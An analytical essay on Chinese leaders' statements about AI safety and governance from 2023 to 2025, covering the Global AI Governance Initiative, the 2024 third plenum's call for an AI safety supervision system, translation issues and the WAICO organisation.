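# What China's Top Leaders Said About AI Safety and Risk, 2023–2025

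## Who speaks for China's leadership, and what would count as a limit on AI

Between 2023 and 2025, the most senior officials of the Chinese Communist Party repeatedly described artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of danger as well as growth. Most of what they said is in four texts. In October 2023, Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles addressed to other countries. In July 2024, the Party's Central Committee called for an AI safety supervision system. In January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, the most senior vice premier, spoke at Davos about brakes for AI. That April, Xi addressed the Politburo, the Party's leading body of about two dozen officials, on AI's promise and risks.

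Foreign observers disagree about what these statements mean. Some take them as evidence that Beijing shares AI researchers' common worry that very capable systems could escape human control. Others think the officials mostly meant political control at home or catching up with the United States. The disagreement matters outside China because competition between the two countries shapes AI development everywhere, and the pressure to build the most powerful systems first makes any binding agreement unlikely (Sheehan, 2024, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*).

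### The order of authority

China's Communist Party makes the decisions that the government carries out. At every level the Party's leader outranks the government's, so a provincial Party secretary stands above the governor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), the Party has 100.3 million members and its Central Committee has 205. Of those 205, 23 sit on the Politburo, and seven of the 23 form its Standing Committee, the country's top decision-making body. Xi heads the whole system. Li Qiang, second in the Party, runs the State Council, China's cabinet. Ding ranks sixth and is the only vice premier on the Standing Committee. The ministries sit below the State Council. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator that has led the drafting of most binding AI rules so far, is a Party body, although it regulates companies much as a ministry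 would.

In practice, authority in the Chinese Communist Party runs mostly from the top down, although formally it comes from the members. Under the Party Constitution (English text in China Daily, 2023), the highest bodies are the National Congress, which meets every five years, and the Central Committee it elects. Article 16 reserves decisions on major national policies to the Central Committee. However, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *CCP Decision-Making and Xi Jinping’s Centralization of Authority* (2022), a report to the US Congress, places ultimate power in the Standing Committee. It also describes how Xi has drawn decisions towards himself, partly by moving them from government bodies to Party commissions. Party media even came to praise "decision by one authority", a phrase previously used as criticism.

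Xi's statements carry weight wherever he makes them, but ministries and local governments have to implement them. A minister and a provincial Party secretary hold the same rank and often want different things, and the Commission notes that ministries and localities frequently interpret the same order differently. Political scientists call this pattern "fragmented authoritarianism".

### What each kind of text commits the state to

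The four AI texts are of quite different types, and strong wording in a text with little authority can easily mislead a newcomer.

A decision of the Central Committee carries the most weight of them. The committee adopts such decisions at its full meetings, or plenums, and the third plenum of each five-year term usually deals with economic and social policy. Xie Chuntao of the Central Party School, interviewed in CGTN's *What is the Decision-making System of the CPC?*, said that preparation starts a year ahead and that the Politburo settles the topic only after provinces and ministries have reached a consensus. This is a flattering account from inside the system, but it suggests that a clause on AI in such a document is unlikely to be an afterthought. Ng (2024), in *AI Policy in China*, a talk drawing on the work of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, counted plenum documents among the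 most authoritative indications of the leaders' thinking. Only the general secretary's report to the five-yearly Party Congress has a clear claim to rank higher; CSIS, a Washington think tank, calls it arguably the most authoritative document in the system.

A plenum decision sets a direction, and the details come later in annual and five-year plans, according to the Council on Geostrategy's *Understanding Xi Jinping's 'reform and opening up'*. The deadline for the July 2024 measures is 2029.

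The Politburo holds a collective study session on a single theme roughly every six weeks, according to a translator's note from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). An outside expert lectures, the members discuss, and Xi speaks. The public gets only the readout, a summary by the state news agency Xinhua that mostly paraphrases Xi and leaves out what anyone else argued. The session produces no decision and formally binds nobody. But the members run the country's main institutions, and officials below them have to follow Xi's agenda. A ministry that learns he wants faster rules on AI therefore has a strong reason to write some, though it has no deadline and a lot of freedom over what to put in them.

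Diplomatic initiatives address other governments. When Xi announces one, he endorses principles that Chinese diplomats then repeat, but he gives no Chinese ministry or company a new duty. Sheehan saw value in the October 2023 Initiative because it showed that the top leadership endorsed a phrase about keeping AI under human control. The phrase had earlier appeared in a soft-law document from one ministry's expert committee.

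A speech abroad carries weight because of the speaker's rank. Members of the Standing Committee have little room to improvise. Under Article 17 of the Party Constitution, anyone speaking for a Party organisation on a major issue must clear the content first if it goes beyond what the organisation has already decided. Ding's remarks at Davos therefore probably stayed within a position his colleagues accepted. But he also chose his words for a foreign audience. A statement in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Hearing on China’s Narratives Regarding National Security Policy* (2011) found that Chinese elites tailor messages to American audiences, and advised analysts to look for differences between what they say abroad and at home. The statement is old and does not concern AI, but its advice still applies, and a warning given both at home and abroad deserves more trust than one given only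 to foreigners.

A foreign ministry spokesperson's answer at a routine press conference ranks lowest, below a statement in the ministry's name, which in turn ranks below one in the government's name. An answer puts a position on record, usually in stock phrases and on a subject that a reporter picked. It may reveal what Beijing would rather not endorse or reject in public, but it seldom reveals new policy.

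### How a phrase becomes a task

Under Article 16, lower Party organisations must carry out the decisions of higher ones. They may ask for a revision, but if it is refused they must comply and not disagree publicly. The Party has organisations inside the ministries as well as the provinces, so when the Central Committee adopts a sentence, a particular official or office tends to become responsible for carrying it out.

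One sentence in the July 2024 decision, unrelated to AI, reads, "We will formulate a private sector promotion law." The Ministry of Justice and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, published a draft for comment that October. The State Council sent a bill to the national legislature in December, and the legislature's standing committee passed it on 30 April 2025, about nine months after the plenum. Officials had begun preparing the law before the plenum met. The leadership sometimes uses a phrase like this to order new work and sometimes to endorse work already under way.

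Many official promises are not carried out. The Central Committee set out more than 300 reforms at its 2013 plenum, but the Council on Geostrategy paper, drawing on the Party's own assessments, judged that they had not fundamentally changed the system. The committee repeated several of the unfulfilled promises in 2024. Outsiders can also judge more easily whether a promise has been kept if it names something they can check, such as the passage of a law, than if it names an "AI safety supervision system", which could describe many different arrangements.

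### Safety, security and control

The Chinese word in that phrase is *anquan* (安全), which covers both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from enemies and disorder), so translators into English have to choose between them. The Chinese drafters of a standard for generative AI services used "security" in its English title, but CSET's translation, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, renders the same word as "safety" in most places.

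China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that *anquan* in Chinese AI policy means the political security of the regime before anything else, and that Western researchers who see agreement on catastrophic risk are fooling themselves to some degree. It cites a later set of standards for AI developers, which list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, at the top. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly, and one set of sample questions treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

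The evidence is good, but it covers only the content that chatbots produce. Sheehan accepts that the safety assessments in China's early AI regulations had the same purpose. But he denies that every later use of *anquan* must have the same meaning, and he interprets each use by looking at the clauses around it. The word probably means political security when it appears among rules on online speech, but probably not when it appears in a list of industrial accidents and epidemics. This method seems right, though it gives only probable answers and has to be applied separately to each text.

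"Controllable" (可控, *kekong*) also needs careful reading. In the April 2025 readout, Xi used the idea twice. He wanted China to master high-end chips and basic software and to build an "autonomously controllable" (自主可控) system of hardware and software, meaning one that no foreign supplier could cut off. Later, in a passage on risks, he asked for measures to ensure the "safety, reliability, and controllability" of AI. Autonomous controllability is a goal of industrial policy. It doesn't limit AI, and achieving it would remove the limit that foreign suppliers can impose. Plain "controllable" could mean that people can direct or stop a system, but it doesn't specify which people or what risks they would be controlling. Sheehan writes that for years senior leaders called for AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" in contexts that pointed to national security and sovereign control over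 the technology rather than to the behaviour of the systems themselves.

Officials usually pair *anquan* with development, using a standing formula that gives the two equal weight (发展和安全并重). A version appears in the July 2024 decision, where the Central Committee listed the relationship between development and security among several that officials must handle properly. The formula has no rule for cases where the two conflict, so officials can cite it either to approve a risky model or to hold it back. According to Sheehan, policy advisers discussing AI often invoke another old Party saying, that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. This saying gives more guidance, because leaders who believe it would see slowing down as a security risk and would probably apply the "equal weight" formula in favour of development.

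### Four kinds of limit

Whether China's leaders are open to limits on AI depends on what counts as a limit. The table's classification is an analytical tool that no official Chinese text uses.

| Kind of limit | What the rule does | Example | Does it directly restrain capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use limit | Restricts what people may use AI for, whatever its ability | No AI system may take the decision to launch a nuclear weapon | No |
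| Release condition | Requires a test, filing or approval before users get a model | A company must file its chatbot with the regulator before launch | No |
| Conditional halt | Requires a stop to training or deployment when a stated danger sign appears | A developer must stop training if tests show that the model can copy itself to other computers without permission | Yes, once the sign appears |
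| Capability ceiling | Caps computing power or ability without waiting for a danger sign | No company may use more than a fixed amount of computing power to train a model | Yes, from the start |

China already sets conditions on the release of AI models. According to China Media Project, a company must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration before it can legally launch it, and Ng explains that the developer must assess the model's safety as part of registration. Ng adds that regulators could extend this process to other dangers, for instance by requiring a test of whether a model helps in making biological weapons. That would be a real gain in safety, but it would still be a condition on release, so a laboratory whose model failed could keep it and train a stronger one.

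Ng reports that legal scholars have drafted versions of a national AI law with special requirements for systems above a certain size. Such a threshold would add duties for larger systems without capping their size. A conditional halt requires someone to define the danger sign, test for it and have the power to order the stop. A leader who says in general terms that AI must remain controllable has not provided any of this.

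### Costly signals and cheap talk

Leaders' statements may also be insincere. Scholars of international politics distinguish costly signals from cheap talk. CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions that would bring the sender political, reputational or monetary losses if it failed to make good on them. Cheap talk carries no such penalty, so a government can engage in it whether or not it means what it says.

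Suppose a government worried about AI would issue a public warning 90% of the time, and an unworried government that wanted to look responsible would issue the same warning 80% of the time. An observer who initially thought the two equally likely should, after hearing the warning, put the odds that the government is worried at only 9 to 8. If issuing the warning were so burdensome that an unworried government would do it only 10% of the time, the odds should be 9 to 1.

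CSET lists four ways in which a signal can carry a cost:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a policy statement or a vote in an international body.
- Sunk costs come at the outset, as with licensing requirements or spending on test facilities.
- Installment costs fall due later and keep falling due, as with continuing verification or an account of the chips in data centres.
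- Reducible costs also come up front, but the sender can recover them over time, for example by investing in AI models whose workings people can interpret.

Most of what China's leaders said about AI in these years counts as "tying hands", a way of making a promise credible that works only if somebody will punish the leader for breaking it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider the opposite case, in which the United States tries to reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary. Chinese leaders seem even less likely to be punished at home, since they face no competitive election and the Party forbids its organisations to dissent in public. Foreign governments can accuse China of hypocrisy, but it is hard to estimate how much that would damage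 its reputation.

Patell and Guest identify two more difficulties. Breaking a promise has to hurt an ill-intentioned government more than it helps, and with very powerful AI the gain might be enormous. A government's intentions can also change as its power grows or as new people take office. Both points apply to Beijing, so a pledge China makes while it trails the United States is weak evidence of how it would behave in the lead.

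These tests give more weight to orders to Chinese ministries, backed by money and staff, than to principles addressed to the world. They also give more weight to limits on things the leadership wants to do. A government that had no wish to let AI launch nuclear weapons gives up little by promising never to allow it, and filing rules give the Cyberspace Administration powers over speech that the Party wants anyway. A ceiling on the computing power of China's own models would be stronger evidence, because the leadership, in Xi's words of April 2025, means to "win superiority" in AI. But a ceiling set so high that only American companies were near it would barely restrict China.

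## The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, at a forum for the tenth anniversary of the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure and trade projects abroad. In the speech, *Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World For Common Development*, Xi (2023) listed eight steps that China would take. The fifth, on science and technology, included only two sentences on AI. Xi said China would put forward a global initiative on governing AI and was ready to work with other countries for its "sound, orderly and secure" development, but he named no particular danger from AI.

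The audience probably shaped much of the text. Xi said more than 150 countries had signed Belt and Road agreements. Many are developing countries, which were likely more concerned with getting access to AI than with controlling it.

The day before Xi announced the Initiative, the United States tightened its controls on chip exports to China. The new rules, described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), updated a first set from October 2022. Their stated purpose, according to Axios' *Biden administration announces new restrictions on exporting AI chips to China* (2023), was to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China's military. Chinese officials are very unlikely to have written the Initiative in response to rules issued only a day earlier, but the first controls had been in place for a year,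 and Xi criticized "unilateral sanctions, economic coercion and decoupling" in the same speech. The Initiative also put China's position in writing before the first international summit on AI safety, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November and where China signed the joint declaration.

A Foreign Ministry spokesperson summarised the initiative on the day of the speech. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) grouped it with three earlier initiatives by Xi, on development, security and civilisation. The spokesperson said the initiative's core components included opposition to "exclusive groups", risk-based testing, a possible UN institution and help for developing countries. The spokesperson left out the sentence on keeping AI under human control, which some foreign specialists later considered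 the most interesting in the document, and kept only the vaguer aim of making AI "controllable".

### What the clauses ask for, and of whom

The full text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) has three introductory paragraphs and eleven proposals. In its introduction, the *Initiative* states that AI brings "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" and that how AI is governed affects the future of humanity. It gives no example of an unpredictable risk, so the term could cover anything from lost jobs to a system that nobody can switch off. It then repeats the standing formula of equal emphasis on development and security.

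The fifth proposal has the most bearing on limits on AI. Part of it calls on "R&D entities", which would include companies, universities and state laboratories, to make AI easier to explain and predict, improve their data, "ensure that AI always remains under human control", and build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. The phrase about human control was not new, but the Initiative gave it higher official standing.

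Taken literally, "always" would bar a laboratory from building a model it wasn't sure it could control, so a reader could derive a halt from the clause. But the drafters didn't define control, describe a test for it, or name anyone to judge the result. A company could claim to comply because its engineers can switch the system off. A critic could reply that a sufficiently capable system might resist being switched off, and nothing in the text would settle the dispute. The duty also falls only on developers, with no matching duty on governments to check whether a laboratory has kept control or to stop one that has lost it.

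The rest of the fifth proposal is presumably meant for governments. They should promote a testing and assessment system with risk levels, and manage AI by tier and category, which means stricter rules for riskier systems and different rules for different types. They should also practise "agile governance", or rules that officials can adjust quickly as the technology changes. These measures could become a condition for release if a bad test result blocked a launch, but the Initiative does not specify the consequence of a bad result or define the risk levels. Officials could rank systems by what they are used for, such as medicine or news, without measuring how capable the underlying model is.

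The Initiative calls on all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible in researching, developing and using military AI. The clause is broader than an ordinary limit on use because it also covers research and development. But it asks only for this attitude, and does not ban any weapon or bar AI from making any particular decision.

The Global AI Governance Initiative is firmer about misuse of AI. It opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order", and calls for joint action against its use by terrorists and organised criminals. It also says that suppliers should obey the laws of any country where they offer AI products. Chinese law restricts what chatbots may output, so a government that endorsed this clause would also accept that foreign companies must follow Chinese censorship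 when they operate in China.

| Proposal | Who should act | Nearest kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| No AI for disinformation, manipulation or interference in other states | All; no one named | Use limit |
| Prevent misuse by terrorists and organised criminals | All; no one named | Use limit |
| Protect personal data and avoid discrimination | All; no one named | Use limit, mostly on data |
| Prudence in military AI | All countries, especially major ones | Use limit at most; no banned weapon or decision |
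| Testing by risk level; tiered management | All; no one named | Possible release condition; no penalty for failing |
| Ethical review of science and technology | All; no one named | Possible release condition; no power to refuse |
| AI always under human control | R&D entities | None as written; could justify a conditional halt |
| Equal rights to develop AI; open source | All countries | None; pulls against a capability ceiling |
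| Opposition to exclusive groups and unilateral coercive measures | Governments that restrict others | None; excludes one way of enforcing a ceiling |
| An international institution within the UN framework | UN members | None; could host talks on any of the four |

The remaining proposals are general aims, such as developing AI for people's benefit and using AI tools to manage AI risks. The initiative contains no clause that would halt or cap AI development.

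Two of the clauses are also in tension. The drafters want countries to make AI technologies available to the public on open-source terms. For a large AI model, this usually means publishing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it privately, and the developer cannot recall it. It is hard to see how an R&D entity could do this and still guarantee that the model "always remains under human control", at least if that means the entity's own control. Perhaps the drafters had less capable systems in mind, or thought that whoever runs a copy would control it, but they don't discuss the issue.

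### An equal right to develop AI, and a cap

The fourth proposal is that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". Any cap on capability would restrict that right, but the two are not strictly incompatible. The eleventh proposal is for equal rules as well as equal rights, and a cap at the same level for everyone would be an equal rule.

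Suppose governments agreed to cap the computing power used to train any model at 100 units, when the leading country had used 90 for its largest model and the next country 40. The cap would apply equally to both, but the leader could barely increase its largest training run, while the follower could more than double its own. Beijing could support such a cap without contradicting the Initiative, and might gain from it as long as China trails the United States. Supporting a cap that let the leaders keep what they had but held everyone else below them would contradict the Initiative.

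The Initiative affirms the right to develop AI without attaching a condition like the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. That treaty affirms every party's right to develop peaceful nuclear energy, provided the party obeys the treaty's ban on spreading nuclear weapons. It also allows five states that already had nuclear weapons, including China, to keep them.

Enforcing a cap is harder to reconcile with the text. A government that suspected a rival of breaking a cap would probably try to cut off the rival's supply of something hard to replace, most obviously advanced chips, and would want its allies to do the same. The Initiative opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. American chip controls are the obvious target, and some readers consider them the main target of the whole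 document. But the wording is general enough to cover a coalition that withheld chips purely for safety. The word "unilateral" leaves room for sanctions by the UN Security Council, where China has a veto.

The ninth proposal also calls for consensus, a gradual approach and full respect for differences between countries' policies. Under a consensus rule, any state can block a cap. To be consistent with the whole text, a cap would have to be universal, equal and voluntary, and the countries closest to reaching it would have the least reason to agree.

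### From the UN letter to the Action Plan

Five days after Xi's speech, China's ambassador to the UN asked the Secretary-General to circulate the Initiative to the General Assembly, where it became document A/78/565 (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). Circulation puts a text on file without requiring any state to vote on it or reply. Zhang submitted it under five agenda items, including one on the biological weapons convention, though none of the eleven proposals mentions such weapons.

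At least one Chinese regulator wanted to use the Initiative at home. In early November 2023, Gao Lin of the Cyberspace Administration proposed that it guide the development of standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. He was speaking at a meeting of the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. Diplomatic initiatives do not usually give Chinese officials tasks to carry out, so this proposal was a modest exception. Gao also suggested including the Initiative in international exchanges, organising discussions of it at major events and promoting it on various platforms.

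China's next step at the UN was a resolution on capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI. The General Assembly adopted the resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), without a vote on 1 July 2024. Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024) reported over 140 co-sponsors. According to China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024), the resolution also favours "an open, fair and nondiscriminatory business environment", which is a milder way of objecting to exclusive groups and coercive measures. So many states probably signed up partly because the resolution offered them help and required them to give up very little. Their support is evidence that Beijing can rally governments around sharing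 AI, but it gives almost no indication of whether they would follow Beijing on restraint.

On 26 July 2025, China's annual World AI Conference in Shanghai published a longer document, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). It has thirteen points. Most of the early ones are about building more AI, and safety is the tenth. The plan encourages "bold experimentation" and calls for fewer technology barriers and faster construction of power supplies, data centres and computing capacity around the world.

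That tenth point is more practical than the Initiative in some ways. It calls for sharing information about AI threats, developing emergency responses to them, spending more on safety research and finding ways to trace AI services. The twelfth point suggests "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", through which one country could accept the results of another's tests. This could become useful, since countries would first have to agree on what to test for. The same document also qualifies its support for open source. It calls for safety guidelines for open-source communities and the free flow of "non-sensitive" resources, which implies that developers should withhold some resources, though it doesn't specify which.

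The plan also drops the sentence about keeping AI under human control, leaving only the general aim of "controllability". It omits the clause on military AI and the attacks on exclusive groups and unilateral coercive measures. These omissions are not good evidence of a change of mind, because the plan was meant for a broad audience and Xi himself used the phrase about human control a year later. But the sentence was evidently not considered essential to China's most detailed international text on AI governance.

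### The World AI Cooperation Organization

At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international body for AI, as Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance and proposes global AI cooperation organisation* reported. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered there. Xi announced it the next day at the conference. Ul Khaliq (2026) noted that Xi had never attended the conference before.

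In the Initiative, China supported talks "within the United Nations framework" on an institution to govern AI. WAICO is instead an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The UN has meanwhile set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both of which China supported in the Action Plan. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who analysed the WAICO agreement article by article, thinks that these UN efforts cannot produce binding rules and that this makes WAICO more important. He suggests that WAICO might one day issue binding principles and contribute them to the UN's discussions.

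The agreement as he describes it falls far short of that. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: making AI available to all, widening cooperation, narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries, and addressing risks together. Article 3 limits it to civilian AI, so the Initiative's clause on military prudence is outside its scope. Its functions include matching suppliers of AI with countries that want it, coordinating strategies and technical standards, and supporting open source. None of the functions he lists involves inspecting laboratories, defining dangerous capabilities or ordering anyone to stop. Members could in theory coordinate their "governance rules" around a limit, but they would have no obligation to do so.

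The voting rules are looser than the consensus China asked for in 2023. A council of all members decides by consensus where it can, and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting. A quorum is two-thirds of the members, so with 38 members it would be 26, and 18 votes could then pass a decision. China could lose such a vote, although that seems unlikely in an organisation it proposed and hosts.

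WAICO's membership matters more for any limit on capability. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* named Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, which also include large groups of African and Asian states. An opinion piece, The Business Times' *Waico*, pointed out that no member of the G7 or the European Union had signed. WAICO therefore excludes the United States and the companies that build most of the world's leading models. If WAICO adopted a ceiling on capability, China would have by far the most to lose of any member, and its main competitor would not be bound by the ceiling.

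Five more states (Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam) signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and by November there were 38 founding members. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China became the first of them to approve the agreement that month. Only three ratifications are needed, and Magliveras worries that WAICO could begin work with three members and struggle to gain more. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, on the Russian site Клерк.ру, says the agreement entered into force on 26 November 2026, but gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting it, so it is not certain that the organisation legally existed by then.

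China has spent money and diplomatic effort on all this. These are sunk costs in the previous section's terms. They are good evidence that Beijing is serious about sharing AI with developing countries and having a say in the rules, but weaker evidence about control, because hosting an organisation or training foreign officials doesn't slow down a Chinese laboratory. On the day of Xi's Shanghai speech, several Chinese government departments also issued a plan for AI cooperation abroad. The Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) began its list of the plan's measures with more data, better access to computing power and more open source.

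Xi said more about danger in Shanghai than he had in 2023. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and for constantly improving measures to "forestall loss of control". In 2023 the phrase about human control was in the Initiative but not in his speech. He didn't mention a power to shut down a model, though an emergency response system might include one. He also listed what China had done since proposing the Initiative: the UN resolution, an action plan on capacity-building, a programme for spreading AI applications abroad, and WAICO. His new pledges were 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI application centres with six regional groupings, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

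## The Third Plenum's call for an AI safety supervision system

Nine months after Xi addressed the Initiative to foreign governments, the Party gave its own officials an instruction about AI. On the last day of its third plenum, held in Beijing from 15 to 18 July 2024, the Central Committee adopted a long decision on reform that includes half a sentence instructing the state to set up an AI safety supervision system.

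The instruction is short, but it carries more force than anything in the other three texts because officials have to act on it by a deadline. The official English version, by the Party's translators, is the *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024). ("Resolution" and "decision" both translate the Chinese word *jueding*.) The committee gives officials until 2029, the 80th anniversary of the People's Republic, to finish all the reforms, and makes Party committees at every level responsible for them in their own regions and departments. The official count is more than 300 reforms, so officials have to divide their attention between AI safety and matters such as pensions, the retirement age and local government finance.

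The Party published the full text on Sunday, 21 July 2024, though sources disagree about the date. After a plenum, the Party usually issues a short communiqué and then the full text a few days later, according to the China Studies Centre, University of Sydney's *Third Plenum of the 20th Central Committee of the Communist Party* (2024). China Daily (2024) reported that the full text appeared that Sunday, and *Resolution Articulates Continuity with Incremental Reforms*, a client note from the consultancy Hutong Research, put Xinhua's release at about 4:30 that afternoon. China Media Project gives the date as 22 July, probably because newspapers printed the text that Monday and some official websites put that date on their copies, as the Shanghai government did with the CPC Central Committee's English text.

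### Where the AI passages stand

The decision has 15 chapters and 60 numbered items, and AI appears in chapters on the economy, culture and national security. The economic passage, in item 8, lists AI, aerospace, biomedicine and quantum technology among the strategic industries the state should promote.

In Item 40, which is in the chapter on culture, the committee promises to "improve the mechanisms for developing and managing generative artificial intelligence" (AI that produces text, images or video). The rest of the item covers managing news media and online public opinion together, governing the internet by law and protecting minors online. The same chapter covers ideological work and China's messages to foreign audiences, so "managing" generative AI here mostly means managing the content it produces.

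The call for an AI safety supervision system is in item 51, in the chapter on national security. Most of the item concerns physical dangers to the public and covers emergency response, disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drugs, and biological hazards. The last sentence is a promise to strengthen the cybersecurity system and to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence".

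The drafters put the new system in item 51, alongside floods, mine accidents and epidemics, which suggests that they had a wider set of harms in mind than chatbots' political answers. If they had wanted only to police those answers, they could have put the system in the chapter on culture, where they had already dealt with generative AI. Hutong Research concluded from the decision that Beijing still saw AI governance mainly as controlling content. That is a fair reading of item 40, the only AI passage the consultancy cited, but it doesn't explain item 51.

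It is harder to judge how much wider, because the sentence on AI also covers cybersecurity, which in China includes some control of speech. China Media Project notes that the national committee for cybersecurity standards had already told developers how to build training data free of sensitive political content. The items on either side of item 51 deal with state security and social order, including the policing of communities. An official who wanted to treat political content as the main AI danger could therefore find some support in item 51's placement, though less than in item 40.

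In item 51, the committee wants to "improve", "refine" or "strengthen" the arrangements for everything else on the list, but to "institute" a safety supervision system for AI. So it evidently thought that the existing rules on algorithms and chatbots did not amount to such a system, or at least not a complete one. It was also less specific about AI than about biological hazards, for which it wanted monitoring, early warning, and risk prevention and control. Xi did not ask for monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI until April 2025, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* describes the plenum's wording as vaguer than his.

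### One Chinese phrase in several English versions

The Chinese clause is 建立人工智能安全监管制度. Word for word, it reads "establish", "artificial intelligence", *anquan* (safety or security), *jianguan* (supervision or regulation) and *zhidu* (a system or set of institutions). Grammatically, the clause could refer to one system or several.

English translations of the phrase vary. Interpret: China, a translation project at CSIS, rendered it in four slightly different ways within one answer of *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, its translation of a Party study guide. The English title of Zhang and Li's (2025) Chinese article, *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*, uses the word "regulator".

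| Translator | English wording | What a reader might infer |
|---|---|---|
| CPC Central Committee | "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" | Several arrangements, with safe AI as their purpose |
| China Media Project | "AI safety supervision and regulation system" | One system that both watches companies and makes rules |
| Interpret: China | "regulatory system for AI safety" in a heading; "AI security regulatory system" in the text below, with "regulator" and "regulation" as variants | Either safety or security |
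| Zhang and Li | "Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System" | A new regulator, which the Chinese does not mention |

The official translators' choice of "safety" is some evidence of what *anquan* means for AI in item 51. The Chinese word is the same each time, but they translated it as "security" for public order and computer networks, "safety" for workplaces, food and AI, and "biosafety and biosecurity" for biology. They clearly chose case by case, and they grouped AI with accidents. But they were writing for foreigners, and Chinese officials work from the Chinese text.

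### What Xi's explanation added

Xi presented the draft to the plenum himself. According to his *Explanation of the Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party* (Xi, 2024), he led the drafting group, with Wang Huning, Cai Qi and Ding Xuexiang as his deputies. The group first met on 8 December 2023. In May 2024 it sent a draft to selected Party members, companies and experts, among others, and made 221 changes in response to 1,911 comments. The Politburo reviewed drafts twice and its Standing Committee three times.

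Xi did not say whether any of those changes concerned AI. Still, four of the seven members of the Standing Committee worked on the text, and the full committee had three chances to remove the clause. One of the four was Ding, who spoke about brakes at Davos six months later. Premier Li Qiang was not in the group, which Hutong Research took as a sign that his job was to carry out Party decisions. In this case, that would include having his ministries do their part on AI.

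Xi's explanation summarizes the whole decision in a few pages, so he had to leave most of it out. He mentioned AI once, and only as a security matter. From item 51, he included the response to public emergencies and the AI safety supervision system, but left out workplaces, food, drugs, biology and cybersecurity. He also left out the generative AI passage and AI's place among the strategic industries. He probably mentioned the AI system because he was listing highlights and it was new. Still, he could easily have omitted it, so its inclusion makes it harder to dismiss the clause as something a ministry slipped into a long document.

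He repeated the decision's wording almost exactly, however, and added nothing about its content. In his general account of the risks facing China, he mentioned regional conflicts, foreign attempts to "suppress and contain" the country and unforeseen shocks, but no danger from AI.

### The study guide and its warning about growth

The study guide gives a fuller official account. It is a book of 100 questions and answers meant to help officials understand and carry out the decision. Question 97 is why China needs the AI safety supervision system. Foreign readers know one line of the answer from The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024), which quoted the guide's call for China to "abandon uninhibited growth" that sacrifices safety.

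It isn't clear how involved Xi was in producing the guide. The Economist reported a claim that he had personally edited it, and Ng said that Xi and other members of the Standing Committee had co-edited the study materials. According to Interpret: China, teams at two publishing houses compiled it, one under the Party's Propaganda Department and the other under its Organization Department, which manages officials' careers. These accounts could all be true if the leaders were named as editors of work that others did, or if Ng meant a different volume of the study materials. It is safer to treat the guide as an authorised explanation than as Xi's own words. Officials have good reason to read it closely, but it cannot add a duty that the Central Committee did not adopt.

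The Economist's translation also makes the line sound more like a call for restraint than the Chinese does. The Chinese phrase is 粗放增长, which Interpret: China translates as "extensive growth". In Chinese economic policy, this is a stock term for growth that comes from using more land, labour and capital instead of using them better. Another answer in the guide, on a topic unrelated to AI safety, praises China for moving away from that model. An official used to this vocabulary would probably read the phrase as a call for better growth rather than less growth.

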